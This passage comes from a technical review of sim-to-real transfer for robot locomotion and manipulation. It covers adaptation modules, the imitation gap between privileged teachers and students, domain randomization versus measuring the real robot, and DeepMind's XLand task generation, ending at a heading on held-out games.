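Here $e_t$ contains 17 facts about the simulated world: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the terrain. The encoder compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t$. Since the real robot can't measure $e_t$, an adaptation module $\phi$ learns to estimate $z_t$ from the previous half second of readings and actions:

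$$\hat z_t = \phi(o_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimizing } \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$$

The module also has to train on the motion that its own wrong estimates produce. At first its estimates are random and the simulated robot staggers, but the simulator can still compute the correct $z_t$ for each moment. The base policy doesn't change during this stage.

Estimating $z_t$ is easier than estimating the physical parameters themselves. A heavy load and weak motors can both make a robot sag, and half a second of joint readings may not be enough to identify the cause. If both need the same correction, the encoder can give them the same $z_t$, so the module doesn't have to distinguish between them.

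Kumar and colleagues tested this in simulation, with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training. The parameters also changed during each episode, about once a second on average.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| RMA, which estimates $z_t$ | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization without $z_t$ | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical parameters instead | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
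| Adjusts $z_t$ after trial runs in the new setting | 41.7% |

RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between plain randomization and a policy that was given the true environment parameters. The last method had little chance in this test because the environment changed again before it could adapt. The plain randomization policy had no access to history, so the table doesn't show that two networks are better than one with memory. Kumar and colleagues write that a single network given the history walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but the table doesn't include that result.

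The split also saved computing power on the real robot, a 12-kilogram Unitree A1. The base policy ran 100 times a second, using the latest estimate from the adaptation module, which ran ten times a second. This works because friction and load usually change more slowly than leg positions.

With plastic wrapped around its feet, the A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. When the robot began to slip, two components of $\hat z_t$ changed, and the robot recovered its gait. It carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, although the loads in training went up to only six. With the module switched off, it rarely fell under loads above eight kilograms, but it didn't move forward either. Outdoors, it never failed on sand or mud. It crossed a pile of cement or pebbles in 80% of attempts and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although it had never encountered stairs in training.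 The indoor comparisons used at most five trials per method, so only large differences between methods are meaningful.

### Using a map that may be wrong

A blind robot detects a step by bumping into it, and Lee and colleagues admit that theirs would walk off a cliff if commanded to. Cameras and laser scanners can measure the ground ahead, but their measurements can be wrong outdoors. Tall grass looks solid, snow leaves holes in the depth image, and an overhanging branch appears as a wall on a height map.

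Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal's teacher perfect ground heights and its student corrupted ones. In 60% of the student's training episodes, the map had ordinary errors. In 30% it had large offsets, as if the robot had lost track of its position or the ground were soft, and in 10% the map was essentially useless. The student combines the map with proprioception through a gate:

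$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot m_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big)$$

The vector $m_t$ contains features computed from the map, and $b'_t$ summarizes the map and the body readings so far. $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, and $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate vector $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying entry by entry ($\odot$) sets how much each map feature contributes. For example, a feature with a value of 2 adds 1.8 to the result if its gate is 0.9, and 0.2 if its gate is 0.1. The student learns to set the gates while it imitates the teacher and reconstructs the true terrain.

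Miki and colleagues then tried to mislead the real robot. When it stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, it lowered its estimate of the ground height as soon as the foam gave way. It raised the estimate after bumping into a clear acrylic block that its sensors had missed. With its sensors covered, it still climbed and descended two stairs, though it hit the first riser and landed hard on the way down. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling, in 78 minutes, close to the planned hiking time of 76 minutes. People had to refit a shoe and change the batteries during the hike.

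The robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, whereas Lee and colleagues' blind controller began to fail at 20 centimetres. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground (1.2 metres per second against 0.6) and turned five times as fast (3 radians per second against 0.6). The speed differences are probably weaker evidence for the benefit of vision, because Lee and colleagues' training gave no extra reward for exceeding 0.6 metres per second or 0.6 radians per second.

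During this work, a policy again exploited a simulator error. The height maps made stair risers slope slightly, and the policy learned to use the slope, which real stairs don't have. Miki and colleagues rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes.

The robot can still misjudge narrow ledges and stepping stones because it cannot see the drop behind them. The policy treats the surface as continuous, so the robot may step off. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot could test uncertain ground with a foot, but training a student policy only to imitate its teacher does not encourage this behavior.

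### The teacher never tests the ground

Suppose a robot has to cross a ditch on one of two identical-looking planks. One is rotten, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right. The robot earns 10 points for crossing on the sound plank and loses 10 for falling into the ditch. For a 1-point penalty, it can also press a foot on the left plank to find out whether it will hold.

The teacher receives the position of the rotten plank as privileged information, so it crosses on the other one, earns 10 points and never presses. The student's observations are the same whichever plank is rotten, but the teacher goes left half the time and right the other half. If the student outputs probabilities, the best imitation is to choose at random, which earns 0 points on average. If it outputs a steering command between −1 for left and +1 for right, and training minimizes the squared error as in Lee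 and colleagues' loss, the best imitation is 0. The robot then walks straight ahead between the planks and loses 10 points every time.

A student that pressed first and then crossed would earn 9. But the teacher never demonstrates pressing. Letting the student gather its own data doesn't help, because the teacher always chooses to cross on the sound plank.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. If the student can represent any policy based on its own observation $o$, perfect imitation under their probability-based loss gives

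$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \;\big|\; o\,\big]$$

This is the teacher's behaviour averaged over every state $s$ that looks the same to the student. The resulting mismatch is called the imitation gap.

ANYmal's student probably did so well because ordinary walking tests the ground. Each step gives the robot information about friction and height, so its history soon narrows down which world it is in, and the average covers fewer and fewer possibilities. The gap matters most when the robot would have to do something it wouldn't otherwise do to get that information.

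*RAIL* (2026) gives direct evidence that missing information is a main cause of such failures. Four imitation methods did poorly in four simulated environments where the student observed less than the teacher. When the student received information equivalent to the teacher's, all four methods matched or came close to the teacher's performance.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found that whether distillation beat ordinary reinforcement learning in simulated walking tasks depended on how randomly the hidden state changed. They also found that the teacher that is best at the task isn't always the best one to imitate, since training the teacher with extra motor noise could improve the student. This is probably because a teacher trained with noise has to leave a margin for error, which the student also needs because it has less information.

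### Ways to close the imitation gap

The simplest remedy is to continue training the student by reinforcement learning. On the planks, this works once the student happens to press and discovers that pressing helps. But imitation has taught it to always cross immediately, so it may rarely press. Weihs and colleagues give a more extreme example. One door hides a modest prize and opens only with a long code. The teacher is told which of several other doors hides a bigger prize and goes there, so it never tries the code. A student that starts by imitating this teacher is worse off than one that learns without a teacher, because it has to unlearn the habit and then still enter the whole code by luck.

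They propose choosing between the two kinds of training separately for each state:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s)\,\big]$$

An extra network is trained to imitate the teacher from the student's observations. Where it succeeds, $w(s)$ is close to 1 and the student imitates, but $w(s)$ falls where the network fails, so the student learns from reward instead. In front of the planks, $w$ would be low, then rise once the robot has pressed on them and the teacher's choice becomes predictable. Weihs and colleagues report better results than with imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone or fixed combinations of the two, though all 13 of their tasks were simulated and none involved legged robots.

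Another solution is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the teacher and student together and reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's. On the planks, crossing straight away would earn the teacher 10 points minus this penalty. Pressing first would earn it 9 points with no penalty, because a student with memory could copy that exactly. If the penalty for crossing straight away were more than 1 point, the teacher would do better by pressing first.

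Researchers can also do without a teacher and give the privileged information only to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, as OpenAI did with its hand policies. The robot doesn't need the critic after training. The policy learns from the rewards it can earn with its own limited observations, so pressing first is the best strategy. But the policy still has to discover that strategy, and learning to walk from partial observations is difficult.

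*HuMBLE* (2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated humanoid. A policy trained in a single stage, with the same privileged critic as the teacher, learned some ways of walking but was less reliable than a distilled student. The difference was largest for sidestepping, which requires precise balance and timing. Single-stage training can therefore produce a worse policy, even though it avoids the imitation gap, if the harder learning problem hurts performance more than the gap would have.

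Several systems from 2026 combine these remedies. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) gives its critic privileged information but restricts the teacher's policy to quantities the student can infer. The student learns from several teachers, one for walking and one for each parkour skill, and then learns to move between skills from reward alone. *SOLO* (2026) gives its humanoid student access to the true terrain during imitation, then replaces the true terrain with an estimate from a depth camera and trains the student further on its own experience.

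Researchers also still separate interpreting history from choosing actions, but they don't always train the two parts the same way. Kumar and colleagues kept the policy fixed while training the module that processes the history. *Continual Humanoid Motion Learning* (2026) instead trains the history encoder together with the teacher, then changes only the student's action network during distillation.

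### Remembering a fall

Half a second of history may be enough to detect oil or a heavy load, but a robot that has lost part of a leg may need longer to find a new way to walk. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) gave their policy a memory of up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. They trained it by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls.

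Its memory also survives a fall. In training, the simulated robot gets several attempts in the same body, and the objective adds up the rewards from all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_1 + \gamma^{H_1} G_2 + \gamma^{H_2} G_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H_{k-1}} G_k\,\big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of attempts, $G_i$ is the return from attempt $i$ alone, and $H_i$ is the total number of steps taken by the end of that attempt. An early attempt that reveals something useful can be worthwhile even if the robot falls, because later attempts count too. This gives the policy an incentive to explore, which a privileged teacher removes.

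Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of ten existing robots that it hadn't trained on. They scored it from 0 to 1 by the distance covered towards a goal.

| Policy | Average | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Receives the robot's measurements, shorter memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network trained in the same way | 0.37 | 0.03 |
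| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, benefited most from practice. On average, a long memory helped more than an exact description of the body. The recurrent network had memory too but still did badly, so memory alone isn't enough. The network also has to learn to use it during training, which the transformer evidently made easier.

In tests on real robots, the researchers locked one knee, and two or three seconds later the policy had learned to walk on three legs. When they removed a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then walked with large swings of its thighs. In another test, a two-legged robot without ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These are demonstrations without success rates. Training the policy took 500 times as much computing as training one for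 a single robot.

### Humanoids in 2026

Two legs give a smaller base of support than four, so a humanoid has less room for error. *Tac4Loco* (2026) notes that a humanoid relying on proprioception alone can react to the ground only after touching it. Most recent systems with measured results also use depth cameras. *Echo in the Steps* (2026), for example, gives its policy the last eight sets of proprioceptive readings, the last four depth images and a gated memory.

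In January, *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) still used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and its robot had to stand still to switch between them. The systems in the table below used the Unitree G1 humanoid. They come from *HC2Robot* (2026), *RPL* (2026) and *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), whose system is called WM-LOCO.

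| System | Test on the real robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| HC2Robot | Stairs, gaps, platforms and slopes, one at a time | 79 of 80 |
| HC2Robot | Mixed course, easiest level | 20 of 20 |
| HC2Robot | Mixed course, hardest level | 17 of 20 |
| WM-LOCO | Stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams, one at a time | 37 of 40 |
| RPL | Entire 50-metre course, there and back | 6 of 10 |

A single misstep anywhere on RPL's course counted as a failure, which helps explain why its score looks much worse than the others. WM-LOCO succeeded in all ten trials on stepping stones and in nine out of ten on each of the other three obstacles. At those rates, it would cross all four in a row about 73% of the time if the risks were independent. The samples are also small, and even a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

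In *SSR* (2026), an AgiBot X2 humanoid made the longest run, walking 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep or a reset. It also crossed perforated metal flooring, a slippery trolley and loose pallets, none of which were included in its training. Four-legged robots have become faster. The robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) used a single policy for stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches. It reached up to 6 metres per second, but only for an instant while dropping from an obstacle.

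Ordinary domain randomization still has limits on these machines. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies on TOCABI, another humanoid. With policies trained using domain randomization, the robot walked well on uneven and slippery laboratory floors. But in harder tests designed to go beyond the training conditions, it fell on rough terrain with every one of those policies. A rival method also passed the laboratory test, but policies from only some of its training runs succeeded on the rough terrain.

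## Is it better to randomize widely or to measure the real robot?

One remedy for TOCABI's falls is to train on a wider range of conditions, but wide ranges slow learning and can produce a policy that performs well in none of them. The alternative is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator, which leaves less to randomize.

### One grip for every object

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift objects that each weigh 4 newtons (about 400 grams). It can't detect slipping, so it must use the same grip force $F$ every time. Friction at the two fingers can support a weight of $2\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, so the object slips unless $F$ is at least $2/\mu$. The real object has a friction coefficient of 0.25 and breaks if $F$ exceeds 12 newtons, so any force between 8 and 12 newtons works.

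An engineer who expects rougher objects might train with friction between 0.4 and 0.6 and breaking forces between 11 and 14 newtons. Any grip force from 5 to 11 newtons succeeds in every simulated world. If a gentler grip earns slightly more reward, the policy learns to use 5 newtons, and the real object slips. With friction between 0.2 and 0.3, the policy would learn to use 10 newtons, which works on the real object.

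Now suppose the engineer plays safe, with friction anywhere from 0.1 to 1 and breaking forces from 2 to 20. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed, the chance of success is

$$\frac{1 - 2/F}{0.9} \times \frac{20 - F}{18}$$

The gripper's success rate in simulation is highest, at 58%, with a grip force of 6.3 newtons. The gripper drops the real object, even though training included objects just like it. About 17% of the simulated objects are impossible to lift, because any force that holds them also breaks them. The gripper fails on the remaining objects, about 25% of the total, because it can't tell the objects apart.

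Penalizing crushed objects makes the policy grip more gently. If it earns 1 point for each successful lift and loses 3 for each crushed object, the best force falls to 3.3 newtons, and the gripper drops just over half the objects. A gripper that could detect slipping would avoid most of this problem by starting with a light grip and tightening it when the object slips.

In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) found a similar contrast with a simulated arm and a puck whose friction varied from 0.1 to 1. When the arm could keep pushing the puck and correct its mistakes, training on the whole range worked very well. When it had one shot at sliding the puck to a distant target, training on the same range worked very poorly, because each friction value needed a different shot.

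### When wide ranges prevent learning

Wide randomization ranges also make learning harder, so a robot can fail even when it has the information it needs. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while the cabinet's sideways position varied. The policy received the handle's position, so it could in principle have opened the drawer wherever the cabinet stood. It learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position had a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it reached the handle without opening the drawer. Each policy had only 200 rounds of training, so longer training might have prevented some of these failures.

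Wide ranges can also include simulations in which the task is impossible. In another task from Chebotar and colleagues, an arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, and wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it. The policy learns nothing about inserting a peg from practicing in those simulations. The researchers warn that such ranges can prevent learning or make the policy too conservative.

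### The case for measurement

Some of the best evidence for measuring the real robot comes from work on motors, which most simulators treat as perfect. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded a few minutes of movement from ANYmal's motors. They trained a small network to predict each motor's torque from its recent position errors and speeds, then used that network in the simulator in place of an ideal motor. The network captured delays and friction that would have been hard to write as equations. Policies trained this way ran on the real robot without further training. The researchers combined this measurement with some randomization, varying the robot's masses and dimensions slightly in simulation.

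*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) questioned whether a quadruped needs randomized physics. Earlier work with the Laikago robot had used both randomization and adaptation on the real machine. Xie and colleagues transferred walking policies to the same kind of robot without either. In their simulated comparisons, other design choices also mattered, such as how stiffly the motors held their target positions, and randomization couldn't always make up for a poor choice. They concluded that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient for their robot. The study covered one machine and mostly ordinary walking, but it shows that successful transfer with randomization isn't evidence that the randomization caused it. Muratore and colleagues cite the study when they recommend identifying the essential parameters before randomizing anything.

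*ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the simulator with a learned change to the robot's commands. A humanoid first learns athletic movements in simulation and performs them in reality while the researchers record it. They then train a correction $\Delta$ so that the simulator $f$ reproduces the recording:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

If a real ankle moves less than the simulated one, for example, $\Delta$ can weaken the simulated command until the movements match. The researchers then train the policy further in the corrected simulator and remove $\Delta$ before running the policy on the robot. $\Delta$ can compensate for errors that no physical parameter describes, but it is reliable only for movements similar to those in the recordings. Recording enough movements is also hard, and on the real robot He and colleagues learned corrections only for the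 ankles.

A programming error led to an accidental test of transfer without randomizing an object's friction or mass. Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Aero Hand Open*, built a $314 robot hand in which seven motors move 16 joints, mostly through cables. They modelled the cables' routes in detail, and cable travel in the four simulated fingers matched the real hand's to within 1.4 millimetres, out of about 44. They then trained a policy to turn a cube. The program drew random values for the cube's friction and mass but overwrote them before they reached the simulator, so every training cube had a friction coefficient of 0.3 and weighed 69.2 grams. The policy still turned a cube in the real hand.

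This is weak evidence against randomization. Nine other properties did vary, including the fingertips' friction, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of their friction coefficients, so the fingers' grip on the cube may have varied as intended despite the error. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the real hand's starting grip and made each command move the fingers 20–30% further. The real cube took about 55 seconds to turn once, compared with about 12 in simulation, and they report no success rate. They say they can't claim robustness to different cubes.

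### What measurement misses

A measurement describes one robot at one time, and robots change as cables stretch and motors wear out. OpenAI's 2018 block policy did much worse after changes to the hand. An engineer who relies on precise measurements therefore has to keep repeating them. Objects are a bigger problem for robots outside the laboratory, because an engineer who measures the friction of one mug learns little about the next.

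Measurement also can't correct for effects that the simulator leaves out, and fitting the simulator to recordings can hide them. If a simulator doesn't model play in the gears, the best fit to a recording may have too much friction instead. The simulator can then reproduce the recorded movement but still be wrong for a faster one.

Muratore and colleagues describe a case in which measurement was enough for transfer, but varying the model still helped. Lowrey and colleagues (2018) carefully fitted a model to measurements of a three-fingered robot and trained policies to position an object. A policy trained on that model alone worked on the real robot, but policies trained on a collection of models centred on the measured values were more robust to modelling errors.

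Measuring can be dangerous too. Random motor commands reveal a lot about a pendulum, but on a large robot they could break something. Safer movements are often less informative.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

Several methods use real data to set the whole randomization distribution, including its centre and its width. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, alternates between training and measurement. It trains a policy on the current distribution $p_i$, runs it a few times on the real robot, and runs it in thousands of simulated worlds. It then chooses the next distribution by solving

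$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{i+1}}\big[\,D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{i+1} \,\|\, p_i) \le \epsilon$$

$D$ adds up the differences between the simulated and real observations over an episode. If the simulated peg follows the real one more closely when the rope is stiff, the distribution shifts towards stiff ropes. The constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions in each round, because the current policy may behave erratically in simulations very different from those it trained on.

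On a real arm, the peg policy missed the hole at first. After two updates, each using three real runs, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. A drawer-opening policy succeeded in all 20 trials after one update. These are good results for so little real data, but the real-robot tests didn't include a policy trained on wide ranges. The fitted settings may not be physically correct, because Chebotar and colleagues found that changes in the damping of the arm's joints could offset errors in their stiffness.

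SimOpt's objective has no term that rewards variety. If one simulator matches the recordings best, the average difference is smallest when the distribution consists of that simulator alone. Only the limit on each update keeps the distribution from narrowing immediately.

BayesSim keeps every explanation that fits. It draws parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $\tilde p$, simulates each draw, and summarizes the resulting motion in a list of statistics $x$. A network $q$ learns to predict the distribution of $\xi$ from $x$. Given the statistics $x^r$ from the real robot, the updated distribution is

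$$\hat p(\xi \mid x^r) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\xi)}{\tilde p(\xi)}\; q(\xi \mid x^r)$$

where $p$ represents the engineer's beliefs before the measurement. The fraction corrects for cases in which the program drew its simulations from some other distribution.

For a pole balanced on a cart, the measured motion might fit either a long, light pole or a short, heavy one. SimOpt's single bell-shaped distribution peaks somewhere between the two, which may match neither. BayesSim uses a mixture of bell curves and can represent both. In the one-shot sliding task, training on the fitted distribution gave better results near the true friction than training on the full range. But Ramos and colleagues generated their "real" measurements with the same simulator, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the simulator leaves something out.

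*DROPO* (2022) is a form of the offline domain randomization that Fickinger and colleagues later analysed, and its recordings can come from human demonstrations. For each recorded step, the program places the simulator in the recorded state and applies the recorded action under many draws of the parameters. It then adjusts the distribution's settings $\phi$ to maximize

$$\sum_t \log \mathcal{N}\big(s_{t+1};\; \bar s_\phi,\; \Sigma_\phi\big)$$

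Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next state in the recording, and $\bar s_\phi$ and $\Sigma_\phi$ are the mean and covariance of the simulated next states. The score is low if the predictions miss the recorded state or are too spread out to be informative. When no single setting fits all the recordings, a wider distribution can score best.

With recorded data, the robot never has to run a half-trained policy, which Muratore and colleagues call the most likely point of failure in adaptive methods. But the recording has to contain the full state. Chebotar and colleagues couldn't continuously track how their rope was bending, so they couldn't set the simulator to each recorded state. Their method, SimOpt, avoids the need to do so by running whole episodes from the start.

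### Choosing a distribution without real data

Other methods look only at how the policy performs in simulation. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keep the engineer's ranges but choose some worlds more often than others. A second set of policies proposes simulator settings. A classifier then looks at how the robot moved and estimates whether it was in a randomized world or in a standard reference world. The proposing policies receive the reward

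$$r = \log D(\text{randomized} \mid \tau)$$

where $D$ is the classifier's probability for trajectory $\tau$. The reward is high when the robot behaves noticeably differently from usual, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign of difficulty. Each update moves the proposing policies towards higher rewards and pushes them apart from one another, so that they don't all choose the same world.

In a simulated lunar landing, the main engine's strength varied from 8 to 20, and weak engines made landing harder. A policy trained uniformly on the whole range failed with weak engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well almost everywhere. Active domain randomization came close to that hand-picked range without being given it. But the method looks for settings that make the robot behave strangely, so it could waste time on settings where the task is impossible. Mehta and colleagues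 knew that landing was impossible below 7.5, so they kept the range above that.

DORAEMON, introduced in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), widens the distribution as far as the policy can handle:

$$\max_{p_{i+1}}\; \mathcal{H}(p_{i+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\xi \sim p_{i+1}}(\text{success}) \ge \alpha, \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{i+1} \,\|\, p_i) \le \epsilon$$

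$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The policy must keep succeeding in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the worlds, and each change to the distribution must be small. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the gripper's ranges would have stopped growing long before its success rate fell to 58%. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization has a similar aim but moves one edge of one range at a time. Neither method has information about where the real robot's parameters lie. The ranges may stop short of the real conditions if the policy reaches its limit early, and they can grow far beyond them if the task is easy.

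*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to replace some of the engineer's judgement. The program first trains a policy in the standard simulator, then varies one parameter at a time to find the values at which the policy still works. The language model receives these limits and a description of the task, and proposes a range for each parameter. It might narrow gravity to values near Earth's, even if the policy could cope with the Moon's. The model proposes the ranges in a single step, with no mathematical rule for updating them, so they depend on how well its general knowledge fits the particular robot.

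### Two comparisons from 2026

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much a few real runs help, using a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a hidden mass and length, stood in for the real pendulum. They estimated both values from 0 to 50 runs with random motor commands, trained policies with varying amounts of randomization around the estimate, and scored them on the hidden pendulum. They repeated the training ten times for each combination of run count and randomization amount. Returns closer to zero are better.

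| Runs used for measurement | Randomization in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | 20% either side of the initial guess | −717 |
| 0 | Full plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
| 5 | None | about −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |
| 50 | 50% either side of the estimate | about −516 |

Ten measurement runs worked almost as well as 50, and no amount of randomization could make up for not having them. Once any real data were available, the best policy was the one trained only on the estimate, without randomizing around it. Fujinami and colleagues, however, had found that randomizing around an estimate helped in their linear systems when data were scarce.

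The result is convincing for this pendulum, but the experiment's design favours measurement. The hidden pendulum obeyed the same equations as the training simulator, so there were no missing effects for randomization to compensate for. The policies apparently had no memory, so they couldn't have worked out the pendulum's mass and length as it swung. Every policy trained for the same 75,000 steps, although wide randomization ranges usually require more. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge the first and last of these limits. They cite two studies in which matching the physics mattered less because the simulator couldn't represent the real system, and they recommend measuring first only for parameters that engineers can identify.

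After 50 runs, the estimates of mass and length were still off by a combined 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, which complicates even that conclusion. The policies evidently didn't need accurate values for both, perhaps because some errors in mass and length partly cancel. When the hidden pendulum was further from the initial guess, randomization did help if there were no measurements.

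Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, used a real arm and hand to compare ways of setting the randomization ranges. In their own method, a vision-language model receives a simulated image alongside real photographs and rates its realism from 1 to 10. A search program then looks for the randomization distribution that maximizes the sum of the average rating and an entropy bonus. The table shows the average success rate over six tasks, including stacking, pouring and inserting a peg, with the rest of the system unchanged.

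| How the ranges were set | Real success |
|---|---|
| Realism ratings and entropy bonus | 78.2% |
| Realism ratings without the bonus | 71.6% |
| Automatic baseline, labelled "ADR" | 69.3% |
| Random ratings, same search | 67.1% |
| By hand | 65.8% |

The comparison has several strengths. Each policy had 50 real trials per task, repeated for three training runs, and the two people judging success didn't know which method they were watching. The random-ratings test shows that the search alone achieved little. Performance fell by 6.6 percentage points without the entropy bonus, which supports keeping some breadth even when the simulator looks realistic.

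But the comparison is less controlled than it seems. Zeng and colleagues say that every simulation-trained method had the same budget of 48 GPU-hours, yet their table of computing time lists 48 hours of training for their own policy and 40 each for the hand-set and "ADR" policies. With tuning included, the totals are 50, 48 and 45 hours respectively. It is also unclear which method the "ADR" baseline used, because they cite Mehta and colleagues' method, which samples within fixed ranges, but describe it as adjusting the ranges automatically. They apparently chose the strength of the entropy bonus by success rate on the real robot, since the best of the four values they tried has the same 78.2% as the final result. That would give their method an advantage if they didn't tune the others in the same way.

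The headline comparison, in which Zeng and colleagues' system scored 78.2% and DrEureka scored 65.1%, is even weaker evidence about how to set ranges. Their system also used touch sensors and a training curriculum, and with hand-set ranges it scored 65.8%, about the same as DrEureka. Plain randomization without those additions scored 45.2%, so the sensors and curriculum appear to have contributed more than the new ranges did.

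It is also hard to see how realism ratings could correct the physics, because a still image reveals little about friction or mass. Zeng and colleagues report that their method reduced the average error in friction from 0.35 to 0.08, but they don't explain how the ratings provided the information needed to do this. Both studies are preprints and need independent replication. Rizvi and Tomar's is easier to check because they have released their code and data. The most useful extension would be to add an effect such as gear play to the hidden pendulum but not to the training simulator.

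## Does training on more kinds of task produce more general agents?

Measuring a robot or widening the range of simulated friction changes the conditions of a task, but not the task itself. OpenAI's robot hand practised in many different simulated worlds, yet each of its policies learned only one task. An agent that can take on unfamiliar tasks presumably needs to train on varied ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran two large experiments on this idea in a simulated 3D playground called XLand. Neither involved a real robot, so they concern generality within simulation.

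### How XLand builds a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds each task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world consists of floors and ramps, the starting positions of players and objects, and a gadget for each player. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three. The game gives every player a goal. The co-players are other agents, which may compete, cooperate or get in the way.

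Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, seeing an opponent or being near a yellow pyramid, using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. A player earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is true, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent receives a first-person image, the forces on any object it is holding, and its own goal. It never observes the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it is succeeding.

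Combining these parts gives more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts for worlds of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games for goals with three alternatives of three relations each. But many of those games barely differ, since swapping purple for yellow makes a new game that needs no new skill. The agents also trained on only a tiny share of the possible games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made up 3.4 million unique tasks and took 200 billion training steps.

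### Choosing tasks and comparing scores

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task for training, the program tried it ten times with the agent and ten times with a random policy. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. Stooke and colleagues describe one setting in which a single run above 450 points is enough to reject a task as too easy. The program trained several agents at once, replaced weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, and slightly altered the copies' thresholds, so the criteria for accepting a task changed during training.

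The agents were trained in five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned points for making their goal true and then false again, which encouraged them to move things around. In a later test, removing task selection cut the agents' 10th-percentile score by about 65%, so a vast supply of tasks was not enough without a way to choose among them.

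Raw scores are hard to compare because some goals take much longer to reach than others. Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's performance on a goal $g$ by the best performance they could obtain from a set of trained agents:

$$\text{score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)}$$

Here $\text{perf}$ is the average return against the least favourable co-players and co-player goals in the set, and $\pi'$ can be a mixture of agents. An agent scores 75% if it earns 300 points where the best mixture earns 400, or 60 where the best mixture earns 80. The researchers ranked each agent's scores and compared agents at each percentile from the worst up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it was at least as good at every one of these percentiles and better at one or more. A specialist that excelled at 40% of games and failed the rest would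 get no credit for its successes, because they would all fall above the median.

### Results on held-out games

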